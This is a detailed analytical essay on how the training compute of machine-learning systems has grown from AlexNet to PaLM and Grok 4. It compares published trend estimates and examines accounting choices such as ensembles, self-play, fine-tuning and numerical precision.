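
OpenAI found that the compute used for well-known results doubled about every two years between 1959 and 2012. At that pace, it would have grown 27-fold in 9.5 years.

An estimate from two endpoints depends on the systems chosen, so the next table repeats the calculation with other pairs. DistBelief NNLM is a Google language model from January 2013 that took 2.6 × 10^18 FLOP to train.

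| From | To | Multiple | Years | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | GNMT | 14,000 | 4.0 | 11 times | 3.5 months |
| AlexNet | GPT-3 | 660,000 | 7.7 | 5.8 times | 4.8 months |
| AlexNet | Chinchilla | 1.2 million | 9.5 | 4.4 times | 5.6 months |
| AlexNet | PaLM | 5.4 million | 9.5 | 5.1 times | 5.1 months |
| AlexNet | GPT-4 | 45 million | 10.5 | 5.4 times | 4.9 months |
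| AlexNet | Grok 4 | 1.1 billion | 12.8 | 5.1 times | 5.1 months |
| DistBelief NNLM | PaLM | 960,000 | 9.2 | 4.5 times | 5.6 months |
| GNMT | PaLM | 380 | 5.5 | 2.9 times | 7.7 months |
| PaLM | Grok 4 | 200 | 3.3 | 5.1 times | 5.1 months |

The multiple depends heavily on which two systems are compared. Chinchilla came out six days before PaLM, but measuring from AlexNet to Chinchilla gives a multiple of 1.2 million instead of more than five million. Measuring to PaLM from DistBelief NNLM, which came out less than four months after AlexNet, gives less than a million.

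The yearly growth rate changes much less than the total increase, because it spreads any difference over the whole period. Replacing PaLM with Chinchilla lowers the rate only from 5.1 to 4.4 times a year. Similarly, an error of a factor of three in PaLM's total would change the rate to 4.5 or 5.7, depending on whether the estimate was too high or too low.

A single average hides changes in pace, though. Compute grew about elevenfold a year from AlexNet to GNMT and only about threefold a year from GNMT to PaLM. GNMT's total is uncertain, but even if it was at the bottom of OpenAI's range, the first rate would be about 8-fold and the second 3.6-fold, still a clear slowdown. Growth sped up again after PaLM, and by Grok 4 the long-run average was back at 5.1-fold a year.

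### Why published trends differ

Published doubling times range from 3.4 months to more than two years. Most of the disagreement comes from which systems and years the researchers chose, since they estimate compute in much the same way.

OpenAI's estimate for 2012 to 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, is the fastest. That is growth of more than elevenfold a year, which OpenAI rounded to tenfold. If that pace had lasted until PaLM, the largest training run of April 2022 would have used about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly 2,400 times PaLM's compute and more than ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

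*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI fitted its trend to 15 systems. OpenAI chose results that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. It left out the original Transformer, which it listed separately among important results that had needed only modest compute. That list also included Word2Vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, and the first generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image generator.

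OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of October 2017, which used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet. The growth between those two systems alone gives a doubling time of 3.3 months, so the fitted trend is close to a line between the endpoints.

Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled. According to Sevilla and colleagues' summary of the result, GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017, and Lyzhov's doubling time for 2018 to 2020 was more than two years. GPT-3 and AlphaGo Zero alone would imply a doubling time of about four and a half years.

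AlphaGo Zero was thus the high point at the end of OpenAI's period and the starting point of Lyzhov's comparison. A system far above its contemporaries makes growth look too fast before it and too slow after it. In a 2024 update, Epoch AI found exactly this effect from AlphaGo Zero and its sibling AlphaGo Master. Growth among the largest models since 2018 came out at 4.2 times a year without the two programs and 3.3 times with them. Epoch AI left them out because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. (It has since cut its figure for AlphaGo Zero to less than 1/200 of OpenAI's, so even the outlier is in dispute.)

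OpenAI's rate was still about right for the years it covered. Even with the Go programs left out, AlexNet to GNMT gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Sevilla and colleagues got 3.7 months when they restricted their larger dataset to September 2012 to December 2017. The rate did not hold in the following years, but OpenAI had been fairly careful, writing only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would *not* continue in the short term.

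#### All notable models or only the largest

Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months from 2012 to 2022, growing by a factor of about 4.3 a year. They used log-linear regression, as did the later Epoch AI studies, fitting a straight line to the logarithm of compute against publication date for 91 systems. This method gives every system equal weight, whether it broke a record or ran on one graphics card.

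Models are scattered widely around such a line. Three days after PaLM, researchers at Waseda University published BERT-RBP, a biology model that took 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP to train, about 1/18,000 of PaLM's total. Epoch AI's data includes both because a model can count as notable if it advances the state of the art on a benchmark, has over 1,000 citations, is historically important or is widely used. In Epoch AI's latest regression, publication date accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute.

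Training compute has grown somewhat faster for the largest models than for notable models overall. In its 2024 update, Epoch AI found that compute grew by a factor of 4.1 a year for all notable models between 2010 and May 2024 (90% confidence interval 3.7 to 4.6), and by 5.3 a year for models that were among the ten largest when they came out (4.9 to 5.7). AlexNet and PaLM both ranked near the top for compute in their years, so 5.3 is the fairer comparison for the yearly growth factor of 5.1 between them.

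The growth rate also depends on the field. Training compute for notable language models grew by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017, but Epoch AI thinks this was mostly catching up. Language models started well below the largest systems in other fields and reached their level around mid-2020, after which growth slowed to a factor of about 5 a year.

Epoch AI's current page on notable models gives two growth rates for training compute: 4.4 times a year since 2010 in the headline, and 4.7 in the regression table, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.2 from 428 models. Most likely someone updated the table with new data but not the headline, though this is a guess. The two rates are statistically compatible, but over the 9.5 years from AlexNet to PaLM, 4.4 compounds to a 1.3-million-fold increase and 4.7 to a 2.5-million-fold increase, so the choice matters when projecting a total.

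#### Is there a separate trend for large models?

Sevilla and colleagues explained the conflict between OpenAI's and Lyzhov's findings differently. They proposed that a second trend began in late 2015, when large companies started training models far bigger than everyone else's. On their account, training compute for ordinary systems kept doubling every 5.7 months, while compute for 16 large-scale models followed a higher trend and doubled every 9.9 months. Earlier studies had fitted a single trend to both groups.

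The evidence for a separate trend for large-scale models is weak, and the researchers say they are not confident in the distinction. They first chose the large-scale models by intuition, then justified the choice with a statistical threshold for how far a model stood above others of about the same date. They describe the gap between the groups as 10 to 100-fold in the abstract but 100 to 1,000-fold in the conclusion. A slightly different selection, with 19 models, gives a doubling time of 10.7 months, with an interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months. Among record-setting models alone, compute grew at the same pace before and after September 2015.

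By 2024 Epoch AI preferred the simpler definition, the ten largest models at any time, and with it found a single trend that slowed around 2018. Its tentative explanation was that earlier experiments had used little of the hardware developers could get, so they could grow quickly by using more of it. Beyond about 10^22 FLOP, it suggested, a run needed a large dedicated cluster and better chips, which took longer to build. GNMT, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, is just below that level, and the slower growth from GNMT to PaLM is consistent with this explanation.

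The data seem to fit one trend that slowed better than two separate trends. Separating the largest systems from any widely scattered set will produce two groups, and the regression on the upper group then depends heavily on the cutoff. Corporate budgets are a plausible cause of the 2015 break, but they would also raise the frontier if there were only one trend.

Epoch AI also checked the rate of 4 to 5 times a year against models that had already been released. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4 times a year predicts a largest training run of 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and growth of 5 times a year predicts 3 × 10^25. GPT-4, released that month, used an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This test is weaker than it looks because the rate was partly derived from the same models. Data up to June 2020 alone would have given candidate rates of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 for the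 largest, a much wider range. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for the largest language models since 2020 is 5 times a year, with an interval of 4 to 6.

### Chips, time and speed

We can use the hardware records to divide the increase in training compute from AlexNet to PaLM into its physical causes. PaLM ran on fewer chips for part of its training, so the table uses the average number of chips over all 1,536 hours.

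| | AlexNet | PaLM | Ratio | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, on average | 2 | 5,472 | 2,736 | 11.4 |
| Training time | 5.5 days | 64 days | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 275 × 10^12 | 174 | 7.4 |
| Utilisation over the whole run | 31% | 30% | 0.97 | 0.0 |
| Product of the ratios, sum of the doublings | | | 5.4 million | 22.4 |

The causes are easier to compare in the last column because it lists doublings, which can be added. The number of chips accounts for about half of the doublings, faster chips for a third and the longer run for a sixth. The product of the ratios matches the operation count because both utilisation figures come from that count.

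Developers had to learn how to use many chips together as well as buy them, and OpenAI's 2018 analysis describes the early stages. From 2012 to 2014, software for training on many graphics cards was uncommon, and most of the large results used one to eight cards. From 2014 to 2016, the largest runs used 10 to 100. The usual method gave each card a share of the examples in every training step, and adding cards this way brought diminishing returns. After 2016, developers found that some networks could learn from much larger batches of examples, so more chips could be used effectively at once. Faster connections between chips also helped.

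The 174-fold gain in peak speed overstates how much the chips improved at the same task, because AlexNet's cards worked with 32-bit numbers, while the peak speed of PaLM's chips is for 16-bit numbers, which store fewer digits. Circuits that multiply shorter numbers are smaller, so more fit on a chip, and each number takes half the memory and half the time to move. Neural networks tolerate the loss of precision well enough that using 16-bit numbers is nearly always worthwhile.

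It is hard to say how much of the 174-fold gain comes from lower-precision number formats. In its breakdown of why training now takes less power per FLOP, Epoch AI credits these formats with an eightfold improvement over the ten years to 2025. If the same factor applied here, the remaining gain would be about 22-fold, or roughly 1.4 times a year. The comparison is loose because the eightfold figure concerns power and covers a later decade.

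#### What has driven growth since 2018

Epoch AI fitted a separate trend for each of the same three causes, using the largest models since 2018. The next table compares Epoch AI's medians with the AlexNet to PaLM ratios spread evenly over 9.5 years.

| Growth per year | AlexNet to PaLM | Largest models since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2.3 times | 1.69 times |
| Peak speed per chip | 1.7 times | 1.41 times |
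| Training time | 1.3 times | 1.53 times |

The use of more chips contributes most to the growth in both columns. Longer training's share has risen from a sixth to about a third, and it now contributes more than faster chips. The factors in the second column multiply to 3.6 times a year, while Epoch AI's direct estimate for the same group is 4.2. They differ because developers do not always publish all three numbers. For models with all three, the product grows 4.3 times a year.

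Epoch AI also looked at utilisation, but had figures for only 22 models. Utilisation in those models rose slightly, by a factor of 1.1 a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left it out of the breakdown because the estimate was too uncertain. The result agrees with the comparison of AlexNet and PaLM.

Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for long. A developer who starts a very long run commits to the chips and methods available at the start, while a rival who waits can use better ones and may still finish first. Epoch AI modelled this trade-off and suggests that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. If only the other two causes continued at their recent rates, compute would grow about 2.4 times a year. Developers could offset some of the slowdown by adding chips faster or by splitting a run across several clusters.

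### What the run cost

Lennart Heim estimated that training PaLM cost $9 million to $23 million, counting only the final run. As a rough check, dividing that range by the 8.4 million chip-hours PaLM used gives $1.07 to $2.74 per chip-hour.

At PaLM's price per FLOP, AlexNet's training would have cost between $1.70 and $4.30. Krizhevsky's two graphics cards cost $1,000 new, though they could be reused for many more runs. The five-millionfold increase came partly from a large fall in the price of computation over the decade and partly from Google spending thousands of times more on its run.

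Spending has kept rising, but Epoch AI's figures for the rate differ. *Data on AI Models* says in a heading that the cost of training the largest models doubles every eight months, or grows 2.8 times a year, but the text underneath gives 2.4 times a year. A November 2026 page from Epoch AI puts the growth in cost at 3.5 times a year and the growth in compute for the largest language models at fivefold a year since 2020. If both of those rates are right, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year as the year before, and higher spending accounts for more than three quarters of the growth in compute.

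In 2018, OpenAI thought that the largest training runs used hardware that cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and it expected cost to eventually limit the number of chips. By 2025, Epoch AI put the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, even though it counts hardware costs only for the share of the hardware's life that each run uses.

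## Comparing systems built and trained differently

The rule of six operations comes within about 1% of a detailed count for PaLM, but it fails badly on AlexNet. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and processed 108 million images in training, so the rule gives

6 × 60 × 10^6 × 108 × 10^6 = 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP

The layer-by-layer count for AlexNet is 4.7 × 10^17, twelve times the rule's estimate, because the network reuses its filter weights across the image. Its 61 million weights take part in 724 million multiply-adds per image, so it uses each weight about twelve times on average. Applying the rule to both systems would put PaLM's training compute at 65 million times AlexNet's, when the proper counts give 5.4 million.

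### Networks that reuse or skip parameters

The rule of one multiply-add per weight in each forward pass underestimates compute for convolutional networks, which reuse their weights. No single correction factor fixes this, because the amount of reuse varies between networks. DQN, a 2013 DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, has about 675,000 weights and performs 2.55 million multiply-adds per forward pass by OpenAI's count, so the rule's estimate would be too low by a factor of about four. ResNet-152 has about as many weights as AlexNet but performs 11.4 billion multiply-adds per image, so the estimate would be too low by a factor of about 190.

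Epoch AI suggests counting connections instead of parameters. A weight that a network applies at 3,025 positions counts as 3,025 connections, and a forward pass takes about two FLOP per connection. The method works for convolutional networks as well as for ordinary layers.

Mixture-of-experts models cause the opposite error. In some of their layers, the feedforward part comes in many parallel versions, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to one or two of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the rule should be the number of active parameters, meaning those in the chosen experts and in the parts that every token passes through, such as attention. Epoch AI likewise counts only the connections in active experts.

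GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model that Google announced in December 2021, shows how much a compute estimate can depend on whether it counts all parameters or only the active ones. The model has 1.2 trillion parameters, but only about 97 billion are active for any one token. Epoch AI lists its training compute as 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a seventh of PaLM's. Using all 1.2 trillion parameters would make the estimate twelve times larger and put GLaM well above PaLM.

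Recurrent networks were the usual design for language before the transformer. They read a sequence one token at a time and apply the same weights at every step, so an estimator has to multiply the compute for one step by the number of tokens. Epoch AI's article on estimation multiplies the compute for the forward pass by 3.5 in its formulas for recurrent networks and by 3 elsewhere. The difference is only 17% and looks like a leftover from an earlier version.

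The article's worked example for a network that processes sequences of images contains a bigger error. Like Epoch AI's other guide, it mistakenly squares the image's height and width, and it arrives at 7.9 × 10^18 FLOP. The correct total is about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP, roughly 700 times lower. Epoch AI's database seems to be free of this mistake, since its AlexNet entry agrees with the layer-by-layer count.

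### How two sets of estimates compare

OpenAI's 2018 estimates and Epoch AI's current ones cover many of the same systems. Where OpenAI made two estimates for a system, the table uses the one based on counting operations. OpenAI published no calculation for AlphaGo Zero, so the table's figure for it is 300,000 times AlexNet's total.

| System | OpenAI, 2018 (FLOP) | Epoch AI, current (FLOP) | Epoch AI's figure divided by OpenAI's |
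|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2.3 × 10^15 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 1.2 |
| VGG | 8.5 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^19 | 1.4 |
| Seq2Seq | 7.3 × 10^18 | 5.6 × 10^19 | 7.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.0 |
| Xception | 4.5 × 10^20 | 4.4 × 10^20 | 1.0 |
| Neural architecture search | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 × 10^21 | 1.2 |
| Transformer | 7.7 × 10^18 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 1.0 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 1.4 × 10^23 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 1/220 |

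Six of the eight pairs agree within a factor of 1.4. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI seems to have repeated some of OpenAI's calculations. For Xception, an image classifier, OpenAI assumed 60 graphics cards running for 30 days at 33% utilisation. Those inputs give 4.4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure.

Two other entries in Epoch AI's table appear to be copied from OpenAI, which gave only upper limits: 0.006 petaflop/s-days for generative adversarial networks and 0.00045 for Word2Vec. These convert to 5.2 × 10^17 and 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists exactly those numbers without marking them as limits. The true totals could be much lower. For Adam, a method of updating parameters, OpenAI's upper limit is about 100 times Epoch AI's figure, although Epoch AI's figure covers only one of the experiments in the paper.

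VGG and neural architecture search are better tests, because their figures differ enough to suggest that someone recalculated them. They also indicate the typical size of the errors. Epoch AI lists the 19-layer version of VGG at 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, slightly below the 16-layer version, even though the deeper network does about a quarter more arithmetic per image. Differences of about 30% between entries in the table therefore mean very little.

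The eightfold gap between OpenAI's and Epoch AI's figures for Seq2Seq, Google's 2014 recurrent translation network, probably comes from an arithmetic error and a difference in how many networks were counted, not from the recurrent design. OpenAI's listed inputs multiply to about 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP, which is not the total it published. The best result in the Seq2Seq paper came from an ensemble of five networks whose predictions were averaged. Five times the correct product is 5.6 × 10^19, the same as Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's table doesn't explain the figure, but it most likely covers all five networks.

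OpenAI explained in a footnote to *AI and compute* (2018) that it ignored ensembles. Epoch AI seems to ignore them only sometimes. In its table, the figure for AlexNet covers one network out of seven, while the figure for Seq2Seq probably covers five networks.

### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. Before each move, the program ran a search of 1,600 simulations, each of which followed a line of play to a new position and ran the network once to judge it. It then chose a move according to how often the search had visited each option. Meanwhile, other machines trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, and the improved network played the next games.

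The final version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days, playing 29 million games and updating its network on 3.1 million batches of 2,048 positions each. The network had 40 blocks, each with two convolutional layers of 256 filters. Each layer has 589,824 weights and applies them at all 361 points of the Go board, which takes 213 million multiply-adds. A forward pass through the 80 layers therefore takes about 17 billion multiply-adds, or 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP, since each multiply-add counts as two operations.

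The updates cost three times as much per position as a forward pass:

3.1 million × 2,048 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 = 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP

That is exactly the figure in Epoch AI's table. To estimate the cost of the games, we need their average length, which *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018) takes to be 211 moves:

29 million × 211 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 = 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The games took about 500 times as much compute as the updates. The 29 million games contain about 6.1 billion positions, and training used about 6.3 billion, so the program learned from each position roughly once. Producing a position took 1,600 forward passes, while learning from it took as much compute as three.

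The estimate for the games is rough because Silver and colleagues reported the figure of 1,600 simulations for an earlier three-day run. Also, some simulations reach the end of a game and need no evaluation, and early resignations shorten games. But the total is consistent with the reported speed. In the three-day run, which used a network half as deep, a machine with four TPUs took about 0.4 seconds per move. At that speed, each chip would have had to perform about 1.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which Google's chips of the time could do.

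OpenAI's implied total of 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP is a bit less than half the estimate for the self-play games and more than 200 times the estimate for the updates, so it must have included self-play. Epoch AI also included self-play at first. In an earlier analysis of large models, it named AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master as the first models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The change to 6.5 × 10^20 seems to have no documented reason. Neither Epoch AI's *Changelog* nor its guide to estimation mentions AlphaGo Zero, though there may be an explanation in the notes Epoch AI keeps on the supporting evidence for each record. The most likely explanation is that Epoch AI now counts only the updates, since the arithmetic matches so closely. Epoch AI's older *Epoch Database Guide* told contributors to calculate compute from GPU-hours or "backpropagation gradient updates" and did not mention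 self-play.

#### Should self-play count?

The argument for leaving self-play out of AlphaGo Zero's training compute is that self-play produces data, and estimates for other systems don't count the work of producing their data. People took and labelled the photographs that AlexNet learned from and wrote most of PaLM's training text. Training AlphaGo Zero's network on the same number of positions from human games would have taken only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP. On this view, the smaller figure should be compared with AlexNet's.

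But the games, unlike photographs and books, were part of the training run. The network being trained played them, and each improvement changed the games that followed, so nobody could have prepared the whole dataset in advance. Training on these games also produced a stronger player than training on human games. When Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games, it predicted human moves better, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours of starting to train.

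People who build Go programs treat self-play as the main use of compute. Wu (2019) estimated in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that his program KataGo needed about a fifth of the self-play computation that Leela Zero, an earlier open-source program, used to reach similar strength. A compute total that leaves out self-play would miss most of that improvement.

Self-play should count, because training compute means all the FLOP in the final run. Ideally, the games and the updates would be listed separately. Counting self-play greatly changes comparisons. PaLM used about 3,900 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero's updates, but only 8 to 18 times as much as the whole run. With self-play included, it is unclear whether GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, used more than AlphaGo Zero.

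Including self-play makes a compute total depend on details that developers may report badly. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess and shogi as well as Go. In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noticed that the reported number of Go training games rose from 21 million in the first version of the AlphaZero paper to 140 million in the second, while the number of update batches stayed at 700,000. He asked whether this was a typo. The change would raise an estimate of self-play compute almost sevenfold without affecting an estimate of the compute used for updates.

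Self-play takes a lot of compute mainly because of the search. DQN also learned from games that it played, and OpenAI counted only the compute for DQN's updates. Leaving out the compute for playing hardly affects the total, because DQN ran its network about once per move, while each update used 32 examples and took as much compute as 96 forward passes.

Whether to count the compute a system uses to generate its own training data doesn't affect the ratio between AlexNet and PaLM, because neither generated its own. The same question does arise for current language models that use reinforcement learning.

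### What belongs to a training run

#### Ensembles

AlexNet's contest entry, which had an error of 15.3%, averaged the predictions of seven networks. Counting the compute used to train just the five standard ones lowers the ratio of PaLM's training compute to AlexNet's from about five million to 1.1 million. Including the other two would lower it further.

The other two networks took more compute to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained them first on a larger ImageNet collection, with 15 million images in 22,000 categories, and then on the contest's images. They also gave each network an extra convolutional layer. That layer and the outputs for each of the 22,000 categories increased the arithmetic per image by about 15%.

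The paper doesn't give the number of passes over the larger collection. If it was ten, and the further training was as long as a standard run, all seven networks took about 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP and PaLM's multiple falls to about 530,000. If it was 90, as for the standard network, the total rises to 1.7 × 10^19 and the multiple falls to about 150,000. Ninety passes would have taken two graphics cards eleven weeks per network, so this total is close to an upper limit.

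The claim of a millionfold increase is therefore almost certainly false for AlexNet's complete contest entry, which combined seven networks. It holds for a single AlexNet network, which is the fairer comparison because PaLM is also a single network. One AlexNet network had an error of about 18%, which would still have won the contest easily. The 15.3% error came from all seven networks, so it is wrong to quote it as the result of 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP, which is the compute for only one.

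#### Failed runs and the search for a good design

Developers usually train many versions of a model before the final one, to choose its size, learning rate and other settings. Epoch AI recommends leaving these runs out of the compute total, mainly because developers seldom report them. The exception is a system whose purpose is to search, such as neural architecture search. OpenAI's figure for that system covers all 12,800 networks the program trained while looking for a good design. Training a single network took about 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP, less than training AlexNet.

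Preliminary runs can use more compute than the final one (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Counting them can change which of two models used more compute. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, but probably more for GPT-5 in total when experiments are included.

The amount of experimentation that preceded AlexNet's final run is unknown. Two graphics cards running for a year could have completed about 66 training runs, or 3.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Counting that total for AlexNet but only the final run for PaLM would reduce the ratio to about 80,000, which would be unfair because Google experimented too. It trained smaller versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, which alone would add about 13% to the compute of PaLM's final run. If total compute, including experiments, were the same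 multiple of the final run for both projects, the ratio would not change. It would fall below a million only if AlexNet's multiple were more than 5.4 times PaLM's.

#### Building on an existing model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. A fine-tuned model's training compute should include the compute used to train the original, because the new model depends on what the original learned. Epoch AI includes it and also records the fine-tuning compute separately. If only fine-tuning were counted, Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned for mathematics, would appear to have used less than a tenth of PaLM's compute.

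Epoch AI's training compute figure for FLAN 137B is probably more than five times too high. Google made FLAN 137B and the chatbot LaMDA by fine-tuning the same base model, so their training compute should be similar, but Epoch AI lists 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP for FLAN and 3.6 × 10^23 for LaMDA. The rule of six gives the FLAN figure if the model trained on 2.49 trillion tokens, the size of the whole text collection, while LaMDA's figure corresponds to about 440 billion tokens. Google most likely trained the model on only part of the collection.

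If so, the largest run before PaLM would be Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, at 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, rather than FLAN. PaLM would then have used about 2.5 times as much compute as the previous record, instead of a quarter more. The ratio of PaLM's compute to AlexNet's would stay the same, because PaLM and the standard AlexNet network both started from random parameters.

#### Distillation and synthetic data

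In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Synthetic data is training data that a program has generated. With either method, the compute used to train a model can be much less than the total compute needed to produce it. Suppose a model of PaLM's size generates text and a developer trains an 8-billion-parameter model on that text for one pass. Generating each token takes about 1.1 × 10^12 FLOP, while training the smaller model on it takes about 4.8 × 10^10 FLOP. Generating the text therefore takes over 20 times as much compute as training on it, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

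When a model is trained on data generated by a larger one, it is reasonable to count the compute used to generate the data, as with self-play. Counting all of the larger model's training is harder to justify, because a developer can use one large model to produce data for dozens of smaller ones, and each of them would then seem to have used more compute than PaLM. Reporting this compute separately avoids the problem. According to DataHub, which republishes Epoch AI's database, the list of the most advanced models now has a column for compute used for distillation or synthetic data. The same column could hold the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's games.

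AlexNet used neither technique. Its training set included cropped and mirrored copies of real photographs, but making them took very little arithmetic. PaLM's developers collected its text rather than generating it. The correction for this pair is therefore close to zero.

### Numerical precision and sparsity

Neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI adjusts its totals for the switch from AlexNet's 32-bit numbers to PaLM's 16-bit ones. OpenAI admitted that ignoring precision made "FLOP" a slightly inaccurate name. For some older systems that worked with whole numbers, Epoch AI counts integer operations instead of floating-point ones.

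Whether a 16-bit operation should count the same as a 32-bit one depends on the purpose of the comparison. For comparing how much a network can learn from a given amount of arithmetic, the two are close to equal if the software keeps more digits where rounding errors would build up, such as in long sums.

A measure of how much work the hardware did should count a 16-bit operation for less than a 32-bit one. Weighting operations by their number of bits would count it as half, reducing PaLM's multiple of AlexNet to 2.7 million. Weighting them by chip speed would reduce the multiple further. In Epoch AI's averages for chips in published work from 2021, peak speed is 5.7 times as high for 16-bit numbers as for 32-bit numbers, which would bring the multiple to about 950,000. The 2018 averages differ by a factor of 12, which would bring it to about 460,000.

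These discounts are probably too large. The 16-bit speeds come partly from special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, which many of those chips lacked for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A discount based on speed therefore reflects better chip design as well as shorter numbers. Counting all operations equally is better for comparing training runs, although it doesn't reflect that PaLM's FLOP took fewer resources to perform.

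Sparsity, the presence of many zeros in a calculation, raises a similar question about which operations to count. AlexNet's developers used dropout, which randomly sets some neurons' outputs to zero during training. Software normally does this by multiplying by zero, as Epoch AI explains, so the chip does as much arithmetic as it would without dropout. Dropout affected only AlexNet's ordinary layers, which account for 8% of the arithmetic, so excluding the multiplications by zero would lower the total by less than 8%.

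AlexNet also produced many zeros because its neurons output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. The usual count rightly includes multiplications by zero, because the graphics cards performed them. Excluding them all would lower AlexNet's total considerably and make PaLM's multiple of it larger.

Sparsity can cause a bigger mistake in hardware estimates. Nvidia advertises a second peak speed for its A100 chip, twice the normal one, for networks in which half the weights are zero in a fixed pattern. Epoch AI considers this speed relevant only to running finished models. Using it to estimate the compute of a training run would double the estimate. The estimates for AlexNet and PaLM use the normal speeds.

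### Which errors could bring the ratio below a million

An adjustment has to lower the ratio by a factor of more than 5.4 to bring it below a million. Counting AlexNet's whole ensemble lowers it that much, and discounting 16-bit operations by chip speed may too. Both adjustments change what is being compared rather than fix an arithmetic mistake.

Smaller corrections can also add up. If 16-bit operations counted as half, and either AlexNet's estimate were three times too low or PaLM's three times too high, the ratio would be about 900,000. An error that large is unlikely because both operation counts are much more precise than Epoch AI's general margin of a factor of three. The table also includes errors that cannot affect AlexNet and PaLM but matter for other systems.

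| Source of error | Likely size | PaLM's multiple of AlexNet after the change | Could it overturn the millionfold claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using 6ND for AlexNet | 12 times too low | 65 million | No, it exaggerates the increase |
| Counting inactive experts | 12 times too high for GLaM | No change, since PaLM is dense | No |
| Counting a multiply-add as one FLOP for only one system | Factor of 2 | 2.7 to 11 million | No |
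| Missing the split between AlexNet's cards | 57% too high | 3.4 million | No |
| Including PaLM's repeated steps | Up to 50% more | Up to 8 million | No |
| An independent error of a factor of 3 in each total | Factor of about 4.7 in the ratio | 1.1 to 25 million | Unlikely |
| Counting AlexNet's whole ensemble | 5 to 36 times more | 150,000 to 1.1 million | Yes, almost certainly |
| Counting failed and preliminary runs | Unknown, possibly larger than the final run | Depends on both projects | Only if AlexNet's share was over 5.4 times PaLM's |
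| Leaving out an original model | More than 10 times too low for Minerva | No change | No |
| Leaving out self-play | About 500 times too low for AlphaGo Zero | No change | No |
| Leaving out distillation or synthetic data | Over 20 times too low in the example | No change | No |
| Discounting 16-bit operations | Factor of 2 to 12 | 460,000 to 2.7 million | Only with a discount based on chip speed |
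| Leaving out operations lost to dropout | Less than 8% | Up to 5.9 million | No |
| Using a chip's peak speed for sparse networks | 2 times too high | No change | No |

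## Estimating models whose makers disclose little

Google published PaLM's parameter count, the amount of training text, the chips used and the training time. A year later, OpenAI published none of these for GPT-4, and most leading developers now disclose about as little. Outsiders have to estimate compute from reports of chip clusters, staff remarks, prices and test scores, and their errors have grown from a few percent to a factor of three or more.

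### Grok 4, step by step

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without stating its training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, equivalent to 100,000 chips running for a little over 100 days. Epoch based this estimate on what was known about the previous model, Grok 3, and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it warns that xAI's statements are often vague.

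The remaining steps follow the hardware method. The chip-hours convert to 8.9 × 10^11 chip-seconds, and an H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the chips would have performed 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. The actual total depends on utilisation, which xAI has not published.

| Utilisation | Grok 4's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 30% | 2.6 × 10^26 |
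| 50% | 4.4 × 10^26 |
| 57% | 5.0 × 10^26 |

The last row gives the total from Epoch AI's own data, which implies the suspiciously high 57%. PaLM reached 46.2% while everything was working, and in a study of research spending Epoch AI assumes only 15% to 35% for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Two guesses are that xAI used 8-bit numbers for part of the run, since an H100's peak is twice as high for those, and that Epoch AI revised one of its figures without the other. Epoch AI's figures for cost ($490 million) and electricity (310 gigawatt-hours) are no independent check, because it calculated both from the same chip-hours.

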